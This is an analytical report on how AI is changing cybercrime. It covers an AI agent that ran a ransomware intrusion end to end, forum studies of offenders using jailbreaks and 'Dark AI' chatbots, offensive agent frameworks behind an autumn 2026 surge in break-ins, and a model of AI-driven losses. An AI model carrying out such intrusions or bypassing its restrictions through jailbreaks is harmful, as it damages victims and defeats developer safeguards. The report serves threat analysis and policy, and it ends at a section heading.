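ZeroFox, a security company, says a shortage of expertise has "very likely been the primary throttle on ransomware supply for years". On this view, too few people could carry out an intrusion from the first login to the ransom demand, and AI agents can now do that work.

The main example is an attack that the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls it the first documented case of ransomware that a language model ran from end to end. It was an *agentic attack*, an intrusion in which a person sets the aim and an AI system carries out the steps itself. The agent broke into one server, moved on to a company's production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted other data and left a ransom note. After one failed login, it diagnosed and fixed the fault in 31 seconds.

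The victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying the ransom, because the agent never saved the encryption key. The Bitcoin address in the note appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation, but it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years. Clark could not determine whether the model made up the payment details from its training data or the attacker controls the address.

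Within three weeks of the first report, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) described a second attack by the same attacker, with the same contact address and a purpose-built program that keeps recoverable keys. The program specifically targets trained AI models, which Clark estimates cost between $75,000 and $500,000 each to rebuild. That gives the victim a reason to pay, but Clark found no stolen data, no website for publishing it and no payment portal.

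*Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes two earlier cases in which hackers also had trouble making money from their attacks. One man used several language models to break into nine Mexican government agencies within weeks. Another, in Ethiopia, hacked at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks.

These cases are strong evidence that AI can substitute for skill at breaking into systems. Crystal Morin of Sysdig said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that somebody with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially run a similar operation. The attackers' failure to profit is weaker evidence, because investigators are more likely to catch and describe clumsy offenders than competent ones. The second JadePuffer program suggests that some of the commercial mistakes are quick to fix. A reputation for handing over working keys takes longer to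 build, although a newcomer could rely on an established gang's reputation by becoming an affiliate.

Lyne and MacColl reply that JadePuffer wasn't fully automated, because a person still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and supervised the attack. Even so, an affiliate who supervises ten agents could attack far more companies than one who does everything by hand.

### Using AI to search stolen data

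Lyne and MacColl expect AI to help ransomware gangs most after they have stolen a victim's data. Gangs copy whole databases but lack the staff, and often the English, to find what is valuable in them. SANS, a security training organisation, estimates that AI can sort in hours what once took a gang's dedicated data managers weeks.

FulcrumSec, a gang that extorts victims only through data theft, has been doing this since late 2025. In one negotiation it sent the victim a step-by-step explanation of how to link each customer's name to bank details, identity documents and loan history across several databases. GuidePoint infers that a language model did the analysis, since the database was too complex for the gang to have worked out in the time available. In June 2026 FulcrumSec demanded $25 million from the drug company Novo Nordisk. The gang, which had a motive to exaggerate, said that a team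 of AI agents had studied the stolen files and that the files could save a competitor three to five years of development.

An analysis like this raises *L*, the victim's loss if the data are published, or at least makes the victim aware of it. In the earlier example, if payment cuts the chance of publication from 90% to 80%, raising the loss from $5 million to $10 million doubles the expected benefit of paying from $500,000 to $1 million. But a larger loss adds no reason to pay if the victim believes that payment won't affect the chance of publication, and that belief seems to explain many of the refusals. The payment rate for pure data theft rose only slightly in the third quarter of 2026, within its usual variation. Nobody has published a payment rate for victims who received an AI-written analysis.

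The stolen data may also have other buyers. A criminal marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened in March 2026 to sell what ransomware gangs have taken. If AI can pick out the useful records from years of stolen files, gangs could make money from the data of victims who refused to pay, and the payment rate would matter less to the gangs.

### Smaller victims and more frequent attacks

Large companies can afford lawyers and tested backups, and they increasingly refuse to pay. Corsin Camichel, who founded the tracking service eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that gangs are moving towards small and medium-sized firms because they expect them to pay faster. Sandle (2026), in *Ransomware's invisible majority*, reports a 77% increase in previously undisclosed ransomware claims and links it to the vulnerability of smaller businesses.

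Small firms were always easy to attack, but a person had to run each intrusion and each negotiation. As with phishing, a lower cost per target makes smaller payments worth pursuing. If AI does most of that work, a dental practice or a small builder can become a worthwhile target.

It is unclear how much of the move to smaller firms is due to AI, since cheap access and the growing number of inexperienced gangs would also produce it. Automating negotiation would save more labour per victim than automating any other step, and ransomware sellers were already advertising chatbots for it in 2025. In IT Brew's *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (2025), a GuidePoint negotiator said that some messages read like a language model's but that he had not yet encountered a negotiation chatbot.

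At least two gangs are already using AI to find more victims. Uren describes an AI-driven campaign in June 2026, linked to the gangs INC and Lynx, that harvested passwords to supply data-theft extortion. Uren thinks the gangs mean to hack more often to make up for being paid less often. This is in tension with the claim that access doesn't limit gangs, since a gang with all the access it could use would have no reason to automate the search for more.

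Lyne and MacColl say that criminals will adopt AI agents widely only if their existing methods become much less profitable. With payment rates near record lows, that condition is closer to being met than it was during the boom. When the payment rate halves, a gang needs twice as many victims to earn the same amount. Some affiliates will give up if attacks are expensive, but if AI has made attacks cheap, the remaining affiliates may respond by attacking more companies.

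## Hacking forums: what offenders did when AI tools arrived

The JadePuffer attacks show what one person did with an AI agent, but not how many other offenders have tried something similar. Online hacking and fraud forums give a wider view, because researchers can read what thousands of members wrote after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Many of these members already want to make money illegally or break into other people's computers. If a lack of skill had been holding them back, one would expect many beginners to report their first successes.

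Hughes and colleagues looked for such reports and found very few. They released their study in March 2026 and later added data up to July.

### How the researchers chose and read the posts

CrimeBB, a collection kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, holds more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, written over more than 15 years. Hughes and colleagues searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "vibe coding" (getting an AI system to write a program from plain-language instructions with little attention to the code). They collected the whole thread whenever a post matched, which gave them 808,526 threads. They then dropped those that began before November 2022, leaving 97,895, the latest from 10 December 2025.

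They read 3,203 of these closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the 122 topics that a statistical model had sorted the threads into. A language model had picked out the other 2,603 as being about vibe coding. Two researchers read the sample and grouped what they found into themes, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

About 80% of the language model's picks were relevant, but its more specific labels were almost always wrong, including the one for people who said AI had helped them overcome a barrier. The researchers therefore ignored those labels. As a result, the study has no count of people who gained a skill from AI, and its main finding is based on the judgement of two careful readers rather than a measured rate.

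The few numbers suggest modest interest in AI. The 11 topics about AI never drew more than 100 threads a month. That is probably an undercount, since the statistical model assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI.

### What members used AI for

Beginners first put their hopes in "Dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertised as free of safety restrictions. Most posts about these products asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking, and hardly anyone described making something that worked. The apparent developers of one product admitted that anyone could get equal or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.

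By late 2024, jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find, and the ones members found usually stopped working within a week. Jailbreaks for models that run offline keep working, but those models were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards help even when determined people can get round them, because the extra work stops casual users and makes large operations harder to sustain.

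Members who could already program got more out of AI than those who couldn't, and they mostly used it for ordinary programming. One member spent an hour failing to download emails with other people's scripts, then got a script from ChatGPT that worked the first time. Many of the success stories came from members' day jobs or hobbies. The researchers found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new vulnerability or to make malware harder to detect. When one member posted instructions for using the Chinese model DeepSeek to hide malware from Windows' antivirus software, another replied that a security analyst would be delighted if all new malware came from people who worked like that.

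Forum members most clearly adopted AI in schemes that were already automated and earned very little from each web page, account or victim. They filled websites with AI-written articles to collect advertising money, ran social media bots and sold AI-written e-books, often earning no more than a few hundred dollars a week. Romance scammers used AI to write messages and clone voices to win trust. Even these schemes took a lot of manual work, because members had to edit the output and release it slowly enough to avoid bans.

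From January 2026, vibe coding became common on the forums, mostly with Anthropic's Claude, as it did among legitimate programmers. Beginners still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful. Others announced that they had finished a program with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

Hughes and colleagues changed their conclusion after seeing these later data. They had coined "vibercrime" for a future in which coding assistants bring more people into cybercrime without changing how it makes money, and "Stand-Alone Complex" for one in which a single person runs an automated gang. In an earlier version of the paper, they thought even "vibercrime" might exaggerate the disruption. In the revised summary, they dropped that remark and wrote instead that AI is intensifying the existing trade in criminal services.

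### Why better coding tools changed so little

Most cybercrime needs hardly any original code. Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, even when it is routine. Forum members can buy a working script, or get it free once it becomes less effective. A chatbot that writes a worse script provides no uplift to a beginner who already has a working one.

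The harder work is administrative, such as keeping servers running, answering customers, evading bans and turning the proceeds into usable money. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues say the illicit economy has industrialised around shared infrastructure that requires this work. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI agents to set up servers, manage networks of infected computers or cash out, though agents ought to be good at such chores. In 2026 they saw some use of agents for dull maintenance tasks.

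*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap at the cashing-out stage on the fraud boards of Dread, a large dark-web forum. It searched about 373,000 posts and comments from 2018 to January 2026 and found AI terms in 0.30% of them. The share was 1.04% on the hacking board but only 0.04% on the money-laundering board, which had five mentions. At the rate on the boards for general fraud techniques, it would have had about 19. These word counts miss anyone who uses AI without mentioning it, and the totals include nearly five years before ChatGPT. They still suggest that fraudsters talk about AI least at the stage where the phishing evidence suggests they need the most help.

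Newcomers also join forums for company and status, which a chatbot can't provide. When forum owners added AI-written content to revive interest, some members objected that they had come to talk to people. Hughes and colleagues conclude that fears that chatbots will teach people to hack are overstated, because beginners value belonging to a community as much as the knowledge. This may be less true of someone who only wants money.

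### The six-stage model of criminal innovation

Hughes and colleagues use a model from *Silicon den* to explain why some criminal techniques spread and others don't. In that paper, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. A new kind of crime needs certain conditions before it can start. Its founders then have to overcome barriers to entry, find a way to grow, clear bottlenecks and stay ahead of defenders, until competition or a shortage of victims limits growth. The last column of the table uses the forum evidence to apply the model to AI.

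| Stage | What it means | AI on the forums up to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | the infrastructure that makes the crime possible | in place: cheap chatbots, image and voice generators, resold accounts |
| Barriers to entry | skills or resources a newcomer needs | little changed, since scripts were already available |
| Pathways to scale | ways to grow beyond a first experiment | clear gains in bulk text, bots and fake profiles |
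| Bottlenecks | whatever slows growth | cashing out, finding customers and checking AI output |
| Ineffective defenders | reasons nobody stops it | AI text varies more, so it is harder to filter, but platforms still ban accounts |
| Saturation | limits such as competition and a shortage of victims | already visible in search spam and romance scams |

Search spam is an example of saturation. Google began putting AI summaries above its search results, so fewer people clicked through to the spammers' pages and each page earned less. Forum members responded by generating more pages, which added to the competition. Some romance scammers said they were losing victims to companion chatbots and that the remaining victims had become suspicious of anything automated. A few went back to fewer, more personal conversations at higher prices.

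Criminals also struggle to pay for experiments. A malware gang can't raise venture capital, so it has to fund new ideas from its own profits. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, compares this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Cheap AI subscriptions make experiments less expensive, but a gang still has to pay to build a business around the result.

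The model doesn't predict how long a technique will stay at any stage. An AI tool that solved the problem of cashing out could speed up a crime's growth, as cryptocurrency did for ransomware, even if tools that write better code had not sped it up.

### A second study, with more skilled offenders

For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (2026), Dupont, Whelan and Paquette worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums. They used its search tool to find discussions of AI and its malicious uses, and got 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. They kept 163, containing 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums, and coded them by hand. They left out threads about sexual images, AI trading schemes and long lists of free tools.

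Dupont and colleagues coded the themes in hacking forum discussions of AI. The most common was misuse of ordinary commercial AI products, at 24.4% of occurrences, and about half of those concerned jailbreaks. The market for purpose-built criminal AI came next, at about 23%. Forum members named 27 such products, but only six came up more than twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams or jailbroken versions of ChatGPT. Doubts and worries made up 17.6%, including the fear that AI companies report users to the police. The researchers conclude that offenders were still at a stage of "experimental curiosity".

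Both studies describe wide interest, disappointing criminal AI products and more promise in fraud than in malware, but they differ in how much invention they found. Dupont and colleagues included forums such as Exploit and XSS, which are closed to most beginners, and judged that 31.9% of the conversations showed high technical expertise. Developers there offered AI systems that phone victims and talk like a person, and members discussed agents that could negotiate with ransomware victims. Exploit opened an AI section in March 2025 because members asked for one. Hughes and colleagues found hardly any market for such AI tools on the open forums.

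Some of this difference comes from how each team chose its threads. Dupont and colleagues searched for malicious uses, so their sample can't show how rare those uses are. The random samples from CrimeBB give a better idea of what ordinary members do, but little information about the most capable offenders.

Neither team can check what members claim. One of Dupont's contributors said they had used DeepSeek to write several remote-control trojans and programs for stealing cryptocurrency. If that is true, and the person couldn't have written them before, it is the kind of uplift that Hughes and colleagues failed to find. But the contributor could equally have been boasting, or have already known how to write such programs.

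### Losing legitimate work as a route into cybercrime

From mid-2025, forum members talked much more about AI taking jobs, especially in programming. One complained that freelance web development no longer paid enough to live on, because everyone with a coding assistant now claimed to be a professional developer. In 2026, many reported falling prices and less freelance work. Hughes and colleagues suggest that if layoffs push skilled developers towards fraud and hacking, this could become AI's most important effect on cybercrime.

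In the decision inequality, losing a job lowers *V*, the value of the best other use of a person's time. Suppose a programmer earns $3,000 a month from clients and could make $1,500 from fraud, after allowing for the risk of punishment. If AI cuts the client income to $1,000, fraud becomes the better option. A test of uplift would miss this effect because it measures changes in skill, and AI has changed only the programmer's motive.

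Older evidence also suggests that blocked careers lead people into cybercrime. Grossman (2020), reporting on a talk about the *boring* study, quotes a speaker who said that people "often get in because the main routes in society are blocked". But the same report mentions that the work paid less per hour than a job at McDonald's. If AI also floods the criminal market and cuts the programmer's criminal income from $1,500 to $800, honest work at $1,000 is again the better option. Hughes and colleagues describe forum members who took low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income from fraud, which suggests that crime wasn't an easy way to make a living.

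The evidence so far consists of worries among people who were already on these forums. Nobody has counted the developers who lost a job to AI and then turned to crime, and some members may be blaming AI for a slump that has other causes.

### Can silence on the forums be trusted?

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking, there would be evidence of it on the forums. Members who found a reliable method could gain status by sharing it or money by selling it, so guides and tools should have appeared. This inference is reasonable because earlier criminal innovations spread that way, but it is weaker for the most valuable methods, which people have good reason to keep to themselves.

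Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and they suggest that this may be because the method worked and people stopped asking questions. A lack of discussion could therefore mean either that a tool is useless or that it has become routine. For hacking tools, the early forum posts support their reading, because few people reported success even when discussion was most active.

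Experienced members also have a reason to belittle AI. In the Dupont study, a malware developer who had criticised AI-written code admitted to perhaps "trying to protect my job". Some other contributors may be undercover security analysts. A beginner who gets everything from a chatbot has less reason to join a forum, so the people AI helps most may be missing from the data. Members already complain that forum traffic is falling.

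Open forums also leave out organised groups and states. Lusthaus (2025) writes that many cybercriminals work in groups that resemble firms, such as the ransomware gangs DarkSide and REvil. Such groups can hire programmers and have little need to ask strangers for advice. Other offenders have moved to Telegram and Discord. The vetted forums in the Dupont study cover some of what open forums miss, but only up to July 2025, before the AI agents of 2026.

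The null result is therefore strongest for unskilled and moderately skilled people on open forums up to the end of 2025. Skill doesn't seem to have been the binding constraint for them, which fits Lyne and MacColl's argument that ransomware grew through better business methods.

The evidence for 2026 is much more limited. Hughes and colleagues read only 575 threads for their update, and their data stop on 10 July, before the rise in AI-assisted intrusions that autumn. Their extended sample has 175,290 threads, which implies about 11,000 new threads a month after early December 2025, up from about 2,600. Part of that increase may come from changes in how the threads were collected, but it probably also reflects a surge of interest in AI.

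## The rise in AI-assisted intrusions in autumn 2026

The forum studies, with data up to mid-2026, found little sign that AI was turning beginners into hackers. Within about three months of their last data, reports of computer break-ins rose sharply in several countries, and AI agents carried out much of the hacking in at least some cases.

### The reports from October to December

The most detailed figures come from Japan, where companies must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. The table combines the article's totals with monthly counts from Jiji Press's *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised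 since April* (2026). The April–June figure is the total minus the counts for later months.

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April–June 2026 | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

Reports had been increasing for months, but the daily rate in October was five times September's. The counts since April leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number of breaches is probably higher.

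Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual review on 3 November, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were fixing far more flaws than before, many of them found with AI, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The review covers only the year to 31 August, which makes the two statements easier to reconcile.

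On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh writes that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation. Four days later the FBI issued a warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces.

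"Super intelligence" here means AI. A Trump administration executive order requires the term, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The FBI gave no number of incidents, announced no arrests and named no group. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks.

### Familiar weaknesses, common tools

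The NCSC's November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI agent look for weaknesses in a computer system and exploit them. Developers made these frameworks for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weak points. Criminals run them on cheap models that anyone can download, or on commercial models they access through illegal resellers.

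According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new, that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In the same post, the NCSC credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if capability includes how fast and how long an attacker can work. An agent works faster than a person, searches exhaustively, learns at once from its failures and costs little to run. Without an agent, a typical attacker could already have used each tool against one company, but could not have used all of them against a hundred companies in the same week.

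Haigh's "step change" refers to the most advanced models, which attackers may not have used much yet. The autumn attacks don't seem to have needed them.

If the weaknesses and tools were familiar, the obvious change is in the labour needed to use them. A Chinese security engineer released Artex, the framework that has received the most attention, for free in the summer of 2026. It took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2 in a laboratory test by the Dutch cybersecurity agency, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). The server was an easy target, and the €2 doesn't include choosing a victim or making money from the break-in. But real attacks have also been quick, and some took under three hours from initial targeting to privileged access, according to an FBI alert of 13 November quoted in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating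 cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026).

The timing fits the idea that attacks became easier to carry out. The FBI dates criminal use of Artex to August at the latest, the rise the NCSC reported began in September, and the Japanese surge came in October. But Artex can't be the whole cause, because Japanese reports were already above the previous year's rate in spring, before its release, and the NCSC names five other frameworks.

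Withdrawing Artex doesn't seem to have helped much. Its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub after saying on 8 October that criminals were abusing it, but copies and a commercial version stayed in circulation. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex installations visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to security researchers, who had good reason to try the tool once it was in the news, so the count doesn't show how many attackers used it.

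### Existing offenders or new ones?

If attacks became easier, experienced hackers could have attacked more often, or people who had never hacked before could have started. Recorded attacks could also have risen because victims noticed or reported more of them. All three may have happened at once, but each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence by early December 2026 |
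|---|---|---|
| Lower cost per attempt | the same intrusion takes less time and money | the Dutch test and the FBI's three-hour intrusions |
| More attempts by existing offenders | people who were already hacking attack more targets | one well-documented Korean case |
| New entrants | more first-time offenders among those arrested | an FBI statement about what beginners can do, but no counts |
| Better detection or reporting | reports rise faster than an independent count of intrusions | noisy tools, and supplier breaches that affect many companies |

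The Korean case is the most informative. On 26 October police in Seoul announced they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million personal records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals, universities and golf courses. The alleged ringleader, aged 32, had studied art and physical education and said he had taught himself to hack from YouTube videos and blogs. 유 (2026) reported the case under the headline *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* ("'Anyone can hack' becomes reality… non-specialist steals 8.2 million personal records with AI").

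His history suggests otherwise. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that he carried out mock attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022 and began the break-ins in September 2025, almost a year before he adopted AI agents. In the 44 days from 31 August 2026, he broke into 60 companies. He had broken into about 30 in the previous 12 months, so his rate rose from two or three a month to about 40. Police said that attacks on this scale used to take a whole hacking group.

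The sixteenfold increase may be an overestimate, since recent break-ins are easier to trace than those of a year ago. Even so, it is good evidence that AI can multiply the attacks of someone who already has the skill and inclination, though it can't show what a beginner would have managed with the same tools.

Other attackers are harder to classify. The security company CrowdStrike linked a series of attacks on Korean banks to someone who may speak Chinese and seems to want money. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that at least five lenders were affected and that police didn't yet know whether they were looking for one person or a group. The FBI said in its November alert that both criminals and states use Artex, and that the tool lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. It didn't say how many beginners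 had done so.

The evidence for new entrants is therefore weak, but it would be weak this early even if there were thousands of them. The Korean suspects had been active for about 13 months when police announced the case, so someone who first tried hacking in September 2026 may not appear in any court record until well into 2027.

### Reports and the intrusions behind them

Detection probably accounts for part of the rise. The NCSC describes the frameworks' activity as noisy and easy to detect, so companies may notice an agent where they would have missed a careful human intruder. Companies that hear about the attacks also have a reason to check their systems. A new reporting rule can't explain the surge in Japan, however, because the duty to report dates from 2022.

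Attacks on shared suppliers are a bigger problem for the Japanese count, because one intrusion can expose the data of many companies. On 13 November an attack on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If they all filed reports, this attack would have produced more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October. It came too late to affect the October figure, but smaller, similar attacks may have inflated it.

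A private count suggests the rise is still real. MM Research Institute, a Japanese research firm, counted fewer than ten breaches a month at providers of such business services until the summer, and 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. Counting breached providers rather than all their customers removes most of the repeat counting and leaves at least a fivefold increase. The firm says attackers are deliberately targeting places where personal data from many sources come together, which would make sense for anyone who wants the most data per break-in.

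Most intrusions can also go unreported. When Seoul police announced their case, only 15 of the roughly 90 organisations had reported being harmed.

### What the rise says about motive

In autumn 2026 attacks became cheaper and, as far as anyone can tell, much more frequent. This counts against the claim that a shortage of willing people limits every kind of misuse, because if it did, lower costs would have had little effect. It doesn't bear directly on the narrower claim that such a shortage limits terrorism, because the people willing to steal data for money are a different and probably much larger group.

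But nothing suggests that attackers' aims have changed. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their activity.

The decision inequality predicts more attacks even if attackers' goals stay the same. As in the phishing example, cheaper attempts make it worth attacking targets that used to be unprofitable on average. A hacker who once attacked only a few promising companies now has a reason to attack many more, even if their desire for money hasn't grown.

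In the expected-harm formula, the number of attempts per person, *a*, rises while the intent rate stays the same. Trials with novices don't measure this rise. The effort and money each attempt takes seem to limit practised hackers more than skill or intent does, at least until they run out of vulnerable targets.

The profit calculation doesn't apply to government hackers, who matter a great deal in Britain. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* gives the NCSC chief executive's estimate of their share. Intelligence agencies also have limited staff. If an AI agent lets the same team spy on ten times as many organisations, attacks can multiply without any government becoming more hostile.

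### Attempts, intrusions and losses

Most of the autumn's figures describe different stages of an attack, so they can't be combined into one trend. The NCSC saw automated attempts on many organisations' systems in quick succession, some of which caused downtime while others gave attackers a foothold in the network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). The Japanese reports cover only break-ins that may have exposed personal data, whether or not AI was used. *Double Trouble* says AI is "thought" to have helped with many of them, but the commission's count doesn't list those cases separately.

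The number of people affected is even harder to interpret. Japan's total since April is 260 million, about twice its population, because it counts people again each time a breach affects them. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds that six incidents exposed more than 10 million people each. But 588 of the 830 breaches reported in October affected fewer than 100,000 people each.

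Losses are the least documented stage, but the Korean case allows a rough reconstruction for one group. After about 90 break-ins, the suspects demanded a combined 360 million won from 38 victims, or about 9.5 million won (several thousand dollars) each, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Parzl (2026), in *KI-Hacker erbeutet 8,2 Millionen Datensätze für nur 210 Dollar*, puts the total ransom at only $210. That figure is from a small German news site and is unconfirmed, but a very low total would not be surprising, since most extortion victims refuse to pay. The victims would still have to investigate the break-ins and warn the people whose records the hackers took.

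When an attempt costs a few dollars, a hacker can fail or go unpaid many times before it makes sense to stop. Low income should still discourage some attackers eventually, and a glut of stolen records may reduce that income further by pushing down the price of data.

### The report linking AI to 84% of ransomware attacks

The 84% in the headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), published in mid-October, is a share of victims rather than attacks. The article explains that 84% of the victims surveyed for the *2026 Ransomware Risk Report* had experienced ransomware attacks in which criminals used AI. This doesn't provide the missing measure of how many attacks involve AI, and that share could be very different. If 100 companies each suffered three attacks and 84 of them reported AI in one, AI would have played a part in 84 of 300 attacks, or 28%.

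It is also doubtful that victims can tell whether an attacker used AI. The FBI lists signs of an AI agent, such as very rapid changes after a failed request, but to spot them a company would need good records and someone able to read them. A fluent phishing email or tidy malicious code could come from a person or a model. Some victims will have missed the use of AI, while others may have assumed that any fast or convincing attack involved it.

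"Linked" can cover anything from a gang translating its ransom note with a chatbot to an AI agent running the whole break-in. In the first case the attack would almost certainly have happened anyway. Measuring what AI added requires knowing how many attacks there would have been without it, which victims can't know. The survey also reports that in 44% of cases attackers exploited the victim's own AI systems. In those cases the AI is something to attack or hijack, so its presence doesn't show that the attacker became more capable.

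Such figures depend heavily on the definition used and the people asked. The FBI attached its AI label to only about 2% of the complaints it received in 2025, though those covered every kind of internet crime and came largely from people who could not investigate. The survey can't measure the autumn rise either. CBS News published its results on 14 October, so the questions must have gone out before most of the new attacks came to light.

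### The NCSC's projections to 2028

In a 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more efficient, and so make attacks more frequent and intense. In June 2026 it added that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Less than six months later it was describing attacks much like these. The forecast was consistent with this, since "by 2028" includes 2026, but anyone who read it as two years' notice would have prepared too slowly.

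The annual review calls it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, that means a probability of 80–90%. The agency's press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), turns this forecast into a headline about the country "facing AI-powered attacks" within two years. A single attack would fulfil the original forecast, so it is very little guide to how often such attacks will happen or what they will cost.

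The agency's staff also differ in emphasis on who will gain most from AI. The review predicts that defenders will keep a structural advantage, provided they invest, because they control the systems under attack and can change them. David Chismon, a technology chief at the agency and co-author of the November post, has warned that attackers will probably benefit more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. Both views can be right if defenders eventually catch up, but the damage done before then depends partly on how quickly attackers respond to attacks becoming cheaper.

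## A forecast of AI-assisted cyber losses and how it treats attackers' choices

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which a team led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI published in December 2025, puts a figure on the damage from AI-assisted attacks, unlike the NCSC's projections. It estimates the yearly losses from nine kinds of cyberattack, first for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help and then for two levels of AI ability. The researchers call the results illustrative and warn against reading them as a prediction. The model is still worth examining because it includes the number of attackers and the number of attempts, which capability tests leave out.

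### Nine scenarios, four terms

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers come from a five-level scale by the American research organisation RAND. The scale runs from a hobbyist with $1,000 and a few days to the top hacking unit of a leading state. The scenarios are invoice fraud by amateurs, data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and against large companies, sabotage of small and of large electricity networks, and espionage against a weapons manufacturer. The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the results are a poor guide to cybercrime as a whole.

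In every scenario, the expected yearly loss is

*loss* = *attackers* × *attempts per attacker* × *chance of success* × *damage per success*

This is the expected-harm formula with its first two terms, the number of people able to commit the act and the intent rate, merged into one. An estimate that AI will raise the number of attackers from 10 to 12 could therefore mean that more people have the skill, that a larger share of them want to use it, or both.

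### Where the numbers come from

The researchers based their estimates for a world without useful AI on figures from police, security companies and the press, mostly from the previous two or three years. They then estimated the effect of AI using tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws that earned their finders a reward). An estimator reads a description of one task, assumes that attackers have an AI system able to solve it and every easier one, and estimates each term of the model.

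The "current" case represents the best AI systems of October 2025, and the "saturated" case represents an AI system that can reliably solve the tasks in both benchmarks. The researchers had to improvise a way to place the current systems on the scale. The best agent on BountyBench had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47 from easiest to hardest. The researchers added those ranks to get 113 and credited the agent with the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105, although it had solved only two of them.

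Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached made estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which both methods covered, Claude's estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates gave a much larger increase in total losses than Claude's, in places more than ten times as large.

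The experts also disagreed with one another most about those three quantities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a count has no upper limit. But two of the three depend on what criminals decide to do, and a benchmark score is little help in estimating those decisions.

### The arithmetic for ransomware

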